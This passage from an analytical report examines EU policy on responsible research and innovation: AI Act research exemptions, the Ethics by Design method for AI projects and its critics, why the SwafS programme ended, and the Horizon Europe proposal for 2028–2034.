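The triage consortium could not rely on the first exemption if its software firm intended to sell the tool, but it could use the second while training the tool on old records. Once nurses began using the rankings for real patients, the study could count as real-world testing and come under the Act. A purely technical check on the hospital's computers might still count as development, according to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*. The paper also describes hypothetical ways around the rules, such as running the system offshore or adding live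 data to a simulation. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reports that stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on both exemptions, especially for pre-clinical research and product development.

Exempt research still has to comply with other laws, including those on data protection. The legislators add in recital 25 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) that all research and development should follow recognised ethical and professional standards. But a recital explains a law and does not impose duties, so enforcement has to come from elsewhere. The Commission can enforce the standards in the projects it funds by refusing or withdrawing money. Hospital and university ethics committees also review some research. A company that pays for its own AI research does not go through the Commission's ethics review, however powerful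 the system it is developing.

### Criticisms and replies

The requirements of Ethics by Design are very general. One is that an AI system should be safe and not harm the physical or psychological well-being of anyone it affects, which is too general for engineers to test software against. Ethics by Design's creators reply that they cannot foresee every application, and that "reliable" also means little until a team applies it to a particular product. Their reply is fair, and the chatbot test shows that some requirements become concrete when applied.

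Dainow and Brey qualify many tasks with phrases such as "whenever relevant", which the team must interpret. They have a good reason for this, since they write that a system that approves loans must be able to explain each decision, while one that manages appointments needs less transparency. But a team in a hurry has a strong incentive to decide that its own system is more like the appointment system.

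Critics also complain that engineers work through preset tasks instead of thinking about ethics. The creators chose this approach deliberately, arguing that engineers generally have no training in ethical analysis and that specific tasks are more useful to them than philosophical discussion. They say the tasks can handle routine problems such as biased data, but an ethicist should work with the team early on to look for special ones. This works only if the team has an ethicist, and the guidance note recommends one for the first phase only "if available".

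The creators reply less convincingly to the charge that the method is cumbersome. They say that a project can take several person-years, and that even 0.5% of that time could amount to weeks or months. For most projects this is wrong. At 220 working days a year, 0.5% of five person-years is five and a half days, or about 42 minutes for each of the 63 tasks. The creators are right that serious work on ethics takes time and that a team learns the method only once, but a consortium that intends to use it properly should budget for far more than 0.5% of the project's time.

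Under Ethics by Design, the people who build a system also judge whether it meets the ethical requirements. Dainow and Brey want someone with the authority to enforce ethical decisions, but in a small organisation they would accept a senior developer doing this part-time. That person would be checking colleagues' work and possibly their own. Dainow and Brey answer that engineers make the design decisions anyway, so ethics has to be part of their routine, and that outside review complements the method. Reviewers identify problems before the project starts, and the team deals with them during the work. This is their best reply, but it depends on a later outside check, which the Commission can order but does not have to.

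Ryan, de Roo and colleagues (2024), in *AI through the looking glass*, argue that Ethics by Design and similar approaches concentrate on what engineers can do and may miss problems that no engineer controls. In their example, a system that recommends crops and pest control to farmers may favour the methods of large industrial farms over those of smallholders if most of its data come from the large farms. Ethics by Design would probably catch the unrepresentative data, but it could do little about the inequality between the farms. The researchers also held workshops with 32 professionals in 2023 and found that many of the problems the participants raised were beyond designers' control. The participants discussed AI in farming and food but did not try Ethics by Design, so the workshops do not show how well it works.

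### Who sets the aims

Supporters of RRI wanted the public to help decide what research is for. In the first phase of Ethics by Design, Dainow and Brey ask the team to include outsiders in setting the objectives and requirements. These outsiders should be diverse and represent the main groups that the system will affect. But Dainow and Brey suggest asking them only which ethical issues they see and how the team should deal with those issues. In the triage example, a ranking tool does not clearly violate any of the six values, so the team could consult the nurses about its ethics, never hear their complaint that nobody rechecks waiting patients, and build the wrong tool.

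Of the four dimensions of responsible innovation, the method does best on anticipation, since teams have to consider misuse and assess risks. It is also somewhat responsive. Dainow and Brey write that a project should not proceed if its aim is fundamentally incompatible with the values, because "Not everything that can be done should be done." Reflexivity is weaker because the method supplies the values, which its creators defend by pointing to broad international agreement, although teams may add others. The funding timetable is a further obstacle to inclusion, since a consortium has to describe its objectives in the proposal, before it has a grant to pay for consulting anyone.

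The Finnish research centre VTT (2025) has presented a variant of ethics by design that is closer to RRI. It adds anticipation, reflexivity and engagement, and has a separate step for jointly defining the ethical requirements before the team implements them.

### Evidence from real projects

There appears to be no published study of Ethics by Design in a real development project. *Adopting Ethics by Design* (Polo, 2021) describes TechEthos's plan to build on the approach, but the plan gives little indication of whether engineers find it useful.

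The nearest evidence comes from *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019), which studied five student projects that had to use RESOLVEDD, a different method taken from business ethics. The students gave some thought to ethics even though they had not chosen the method. This slightly supports making such methods compulsory, which the Commission has not done with Ethics by Design. But the sample was very small, and thinking about ethics does not necessarily lead to a better system. The Commission could start collecting direct evidence by counting how many AI proposals in its files mention Ethics by Design and then asking the funded teams what they changed because of it.

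## How widely the framework was used and why it lost its programme

RRI was supposed to apply across Horizon 2020, but few projects outside SwafS took it up. Most grant holders who answered a survey did not know the term. In 2018 the Commission proposed a successor to Horizon 2020 that left out SwafS. Parliament had restored SwafS when the Commission left it out of an earlier proposal, but did not do so this time.

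### From strategy to scoring

Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues (2020), in *Improve Alignment Of Research Policy And Societal Values*, carried out the widest study of uptake, using the six keys as their measure. They read the documents for 19 parts of Horizon 2020, from policy papers to calls, proposal templates and evaluation criteria, and interviewed 257 people from seven groups with a stake in the programme. They also ran text-mining software on the stated objectives of all 13,644 projects then listed on CORDIS. The software counted 10 to 12 keywords for each key and gave every project six scores.

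RRI featured in the general strategy, but less in the calls for proposals, and was largely absent from the evaluation criteria. People working on funded projects often knew little about it, even where the official documents for their field mentioned it. The researchers conclude that most references to RRI were either poorly informed or empty. Applicants had little reason to do better because space in a proposal is limited and evaluators in most fields gave no marks for RRI.

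Novitzky and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 grants, conducted by MoRRI, the Commission's monitoring project. The vast majority were unfamiliar with RRI. Novitzky and colleagues acknowledge that these researchers may still work responsibly, since a researcher can consult patients or publish data without knowing the Commission's name for it. The survey report also dates from October 2017, when Horizon 2020 had three years left.

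The 2020 study is limited because it was done before the programme finished and the researchers had fewer interviews than they wanted. They also warn against comparing totals between documents, interviews and projects, because the amount of material differed. The keyword scores measure what applicants wrote in a short summary, so a team could mention public engagement and then hold only one open evening, or work with patients for three years without using any of the keywords.

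The Commission's project officers flagged projects in which citizens, civil society groups or "other societal actors" helped to shape the research. *A new Horizon for Society?* (Meier and Byland, 2020), an analysis for the Swiss research office in Brussels, reports that they had flagged 11% of projects on average by January 2020. The share was about 80% in SwafS, 2.4% in a scheme for small companies and 0.3% in the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research. The definition is loose, since "other societal actors" could be almost anyone, but it also leaves out projects that worked only on gender equality or open access.

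### The industrial programme

Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020*, looked more closely at eight of the 19 parts, using documents and 112 interviews. The table shows how far RRI got in each.

| Part of Horizon 2020 | Budget (€ billion) | Where RRI appeared |
|---|---|---|
| European Research Council | 13.0 | Nowhere of significance |
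| Euratom (nuclear research) | 1.6 (to 2018) | Nowhere of significance |
| Industrial technologies, including ICT | 13.0 | A few elements in projects |
| Widening participation (for countries with weaker research systems) | 0.9 | A general statement in the work programme |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (research careers) | 6.1 | Work programme, calls and projects |
| Environment and climate | 3.0 | Work programme, calls and projects |
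| Security | 1.7 | Work programme, calls and projects |
| Food and farming | 3.7 | All of these and the evaluation criteria |

The classification is rough, but the first three rows account for nearly two thirds of the money, and food and farming for about 9%. In their conclusion, the researchers also credit the environment programme with RRI at every level, which contradicts their results. They add that the food projects mostly involved farmers and companies because this suited the research, and that the Commission's version of RRI had little to do with it. One person who tried to introduce RRI to a food project found that colleagues took the suggestion as an accusation that they had been irresponsible in the past.

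The industrial line matters most for AI because it included ICT. Interviewees from this line thought ethics was important and knew about open access, but showed little awareness of RRI as a general idea. Some saw RRI as a possible way to deal with regulation, such as data protection law. Others worried that open access and ethical standards would help their competitors. Interviewees admitted that gender equality was often reduced to a bare minimum in practice. Tabarés and colleagues conclude that only a few projects treated the keys as more than box-ticking.

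Security research also uses a good deal of software that monitors or sorts people. Its documents listed citizens among the groups to consult, but the "citizens" were practitioners, public authorities and industry representatives. Some security projects had a team dedicated to responsible research, and one interviewee wondered how much such teams interacted with everyone else. Owen and colleagues made the same complaint about RRI in ICT.

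These findings provide little evidence about AI. The team interviewed 11 to 18 people for each part of Horizon 2020, and the industrial line also covered space, biotechnology, nanotechnology, materials and manufacturing, so it can have included only a few people who worked on AI. The results do not separate them from the rest. The study describes the situation in 2018, so it misses projects from the last calls.

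It is also not an independent check on the 2020 study, because the two share four authors and both came out of NewHoRRIzon, an EU-funded project set up to assess and promote RRI. One of these authors, Erich Griessler, also led the study of RRI's decline discussed below. The Commission's flags are therefore a valuable second source, despite their loose definition.

### Culture or incentives

Tabarés and colleagues found several obstacles to RRI. Applicants lacked the skills and money for it, and most of the national contact points, who advise applicants in each country, could not help because they did not know the concept either. Companies wanted secrecy, and nobody had a clear mandate. But the researchers thought the most common and persistent obstacles were cultural, such as the belief that science is neutral or that innovation exists to create growth.

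The history of open access suggests that incentives mattered at least as much. Horizon 2020 grant agreements required researchers to make every peer-reviewed publication free to read, and even interviewees in the ERC, where RRI met the most hostility, knew about this key. Meier and Byland report that open access is widely considered a success. However, open access is a favourable case for compulsion, because a team can put a finished paper online without changing its research.

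Applicants to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions had to fill in a table of ethics issues, but the programme told evaluators not to consider ethics when they scored proposals. Interviewees said that applicants treated the table as a form-filling exercise and reduced ethics to data management. Scoring proposals on RRI would have given applicants a reason to read about it. It would also have led many of them to write polished promises about stakeholders, and the Commission had no adequate system for checking whether teams kept their promises.

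### How SwafS ended

In June 2015 Carlos Moedas, the new Commissioner for research, set three goals for EU research policy: open innovation, open science and openness to the world. These "three Os" overlapped with RRI, and his 2016 strategy referred approvingly to RRI's work on public engagement, but RRI now had to fit in with the Commissioner's newer agenda.

Open science had mainly meant free access to publications and data. The Commission gradually widened the term to include research integrity, education and citizen science, in which members of the public take part in research. The wider definition covered much of what SwafS did but left out RRI's central question of whether a piece of research is worth doing.

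The Commission published its proposal for Horizon Europe in June 2018 without including SwafS. The national contact points for SwafS organised a petition, and supporters of RRI later issued a "Pathways Declaration". They argued that universities and funders were only beginning to change, so ending the programme would lose the EU the benefit of what it had already spent. Parliament and the Council reached a partial agreement on Horizon Europe in March 2019 without restoring SwafS. In June 2019 the Commission dissolved the SwafS unit and moved its work into a new Open Science unit, which had a sub-unit called Science in Society.

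The Commission received more complaints during a public consultation that year. It responded by giving gender equality more weight in its plans, but it did not make RRI a cross-cutting issue again.

Officials said that SwafS had already succeeded as a catalyst for change in universities and research funders, so continuing it would achieve little. They had some evidence for this view. By February 2020 the Commission had recorded about 400 institutional changes under SwafS, against a target of 100, and Horizon 2020 as a whole had six times as many citizen science projects as SwafS alone. But the 400 included one-off activities that would stop when the grant ended. A catalyst should also have had some effect outside SwafS, but the 11% average suggests that RRI had spread little there.

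### Why it lost

Griessler and colleagues attribute the loss of the programme for responsible research and innovation (RRI) to four weaknesses. The definition of RRI was unstable, and the Commission reworded it several times between 2011 and 2021. RRI also had a weak legal basis, a small budget and an insecure position within the Commission, where sceptics replaced sympathetic senior officials. Its supporters weakened it further by arguing over the Commission's thematic "keys" for RRI, so policymakers never heard one clear message.

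Two of these weaknesses, the legal basis and the budget, partly restate the result they are meant to explain. RRI's legal basis in Horizon 2020 was quite strong, since the regulation gave SwafS its own heading and made RRI a cross-cutting issue, and the budget had grown with each programme. Both became weak in Horizon Europe.

The part of their account about allies and access is more convincing. People working on gender equality, research ethics or science communication had causes older than RRI, and did not want to risk what they had won for somebody else's umbrella term. The outcome fits this, because gender equality and ethics kept their own places in Horizon Europe. RRI's supporters outside the Commission also did not know where the real negotiations were happening, and had no organisation for day-to-day lobbying.

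Critics argued that RRI was vague, burdensome and a threat to scientific freedom. They were largely right about the vagueness. Even Arie Rip, the former chair of the programme's advisory group, suggested that RRI might be "an emperor without clothes". But RRI was no clearer when Parliament rescued SwafS before Horizon 2020, so vagueness alone cannot explain why nobody rescued it the second time. The vagueness may have done more damage by then, because applicants and evaluators had spent several years trying to work with the term.

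The complaint that RRI burdened applicants is weaker. One interviewee objected that RRI took up space in an ERC application that applicants could use to show how excellent their research was. Yet the ERC never asked for RRI, and most other evaluators did not score it. Critics were mostly anticipating a burden, though it would have become real if RRI's supporters had got the evaluation criteria they wanted.

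Scientific freedom is a serious objection to requiring public consultation in the ERC, where researchers choose their own questions and evaluators judge only excellence. Such a requirement could push researchers towards popular or immediately useful subjects. The objection is much weaker in the industrial line, where the Commission had already chosen the topics, often with economic growth in mind. Asking citizens about those topics would have taken little freedom from the scientists.

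The uptake studies did not cause the closure of SwafS. Novitzky and colleagues published theirs in July 2020, two years after the Commission's proposal and one year after it dissolved the unit. The Commission already had evidence of poor uptake, including the MoRRI survey and its own interim evaluation of 2017, which called the results encouraging but "highly uneven". The same evaluation described SwafS as highly relevant, and experts thought its budget relatively low. This evidence could have supported either closing SwafS or giving it more money.

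The Commission had already tried to drop the programme when RRI hardly existed as a policy. This suggests that the programme's weak position among senior officials mattered more than anything researchers discovered about RRI in use. Griessler and his co-authors had worked on RRI projects for years and relied mostly on published sources, so a fuller account would need an explanation from the officials who made the 2018 decision.

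### What Horizon Europe kept

RRI remains in EU law. The specific programme for Horizon Europe includes "promoting responsible research and innovation" among its operational objectives, with a reference to the precautionary principle. This objective is binding, but it is one of many and does not oblige any particular applicant to do anything. A recital in the main regulation also calls for citizens and civil society organisations to help design research agendas and content, but it is only a guide to interpretation.

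Most of the old SwafS subjects moved to a budget line called "Reforming and enhancing the European R&I system". Its budget is usually given as €400 million. *A New Horizon for the SwafS Areas*, a factsheet from the network of SwafS contact points (SiS.net, 2021), gives €438 million in current prices, or about 0.46% of Horizon Europe's budget, compared with the 0.6% of Horizon 2020's budget that went to SwafS.

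The cut was deeper than this comparison implies, because 14 kinds of action share the budget line, including international cooperation and advice to governments on research policy. SiS.net counts five of these as covering SwafS subjects, and Meier and Byland count seven or eight. If each kind got an equal share, the SwafS subjects would have between €156 million and €250 million, compared with €462 million before. The law does not fix the shares, so the amount depends on the work programmes.

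Work on AI ethics continued on this smaller scale. The irecs project developed training on new technologies, including AI in healthcare, for research ethics committees and researchers. AIOLIA, which began in 2025, is turning general principles of AI ethics into practical guidance and training. Both projects are closer to SIENNA's work on research ethics than to the broader aim of letting the public influence what researchers build.

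Unlike RRI as a whole, open science became part of how evaluators score proposals. In March 2020 officials were still discussing whether to include it, and Meier and Byland predicted that doing so would also give RRI a considerable boost. The Commission did include it, and evaluators consider the quality of open science practices when they score the excellence of a Horizon Europe research proposal. These practices include one part of RRI, the involvement of citizens and end users, but only "where appropriate", and applicants can usually find a reason why involving citizens is not appropriate.

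### The proposal for 2028–2034

The next programme will also be called Horizon Europe. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of €175 billion for it and close links with a new European Competitiveness Fund, which would help bring research results to market. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) keeps ethics, research integrity, gender equality and open science among the programme's principles. It also lists "next generation AI", developed with European scientists and industry, among several possible large joint projects, or "moonshots".

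Von Schomberg and Böschen (2025) write in *Advancing Open, Responsible Research and Innovation*, a working paper from RWTH Aachen University, that RRI is no longer an operational objective, which they call a watering down. They especially object to a passage about innovation that "facilitates societal acceptance of technologies". Von Schomberg's original definition required innovations to be acceptable, meaning that people have good reasons to accept them. A company can win acceptance through advertising without making its product more acceptable. Von Schomberg and Böschen add that campaigns for acceptance often provoke resistance.

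They are defending von Schomberg's own idea, with money from an EU project that promotes it, but their point about the wording is sound. They acknowledge that the proposal still encourages civic engagement, and that an optimist could find co-design with citizens in the plans for the EU's "missions", large programmes on problems such as cancer and climate change. But they object that nobody has specified how any of it should happen. They want RRI restored as an objective and RRI experts attached to every mission.

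The Commission also wants to make applying easier through fewer and shorter topic descriptions that leave applicants more freedom. This could matter as much as the lost objective, because RRI usually reached researchers outside SwafS through a sentence in a topic description, and shorter texts would leave less room for such sentences. In the consultation the Commission held beforehand, most respondents with experience of Horizon Europe were positive about the clarity of its calls, and named the application procedure and the timeline as the main weak points.

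The European Parliament (2026) published Christian Ehler's draft report on the proposal in March. Ehler, the member responsible for the file, proposed that councils of experts from science, innovation, industry and civil society should guide collaborative research, while full-time expert teams design the calls. The teams would have to talk to civil society as well as to companies and investors. This could give outsiders more influence over what the EU funds than SwafS did. But Ehler's main justification was that people with a record in innovation should run the programme. Putting a few civil society experts on a council would also involve the public much less broadly than RRI's supporters had in mind.

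The Council agreed a partial negotiating position on 26 June 2026 (Κωστάκη, *Το Συμβούλιο της ΕΕ συμφώνησε στη θέση του για το νέο πρόγραμμα*, Cyprus News Agency, 2026). Parliament's research committee adopted its own position on 10 November, by 67 votes to 1 with 18 abstentions. It asked for €200 billion and a single council of at least 30 independent experts, again including civil society (*EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Seven university associations had also called for at least €200 billion in *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (EUA, 2026).

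When the committee voted, the full Parliament still had to approve the position, and talks could not start until the governments had agreed a complete mandate, including the level of funding. RRI's supporters therefore still had a chance to get the objective restored if they could find members of Parliament or governments willing to ask for it.
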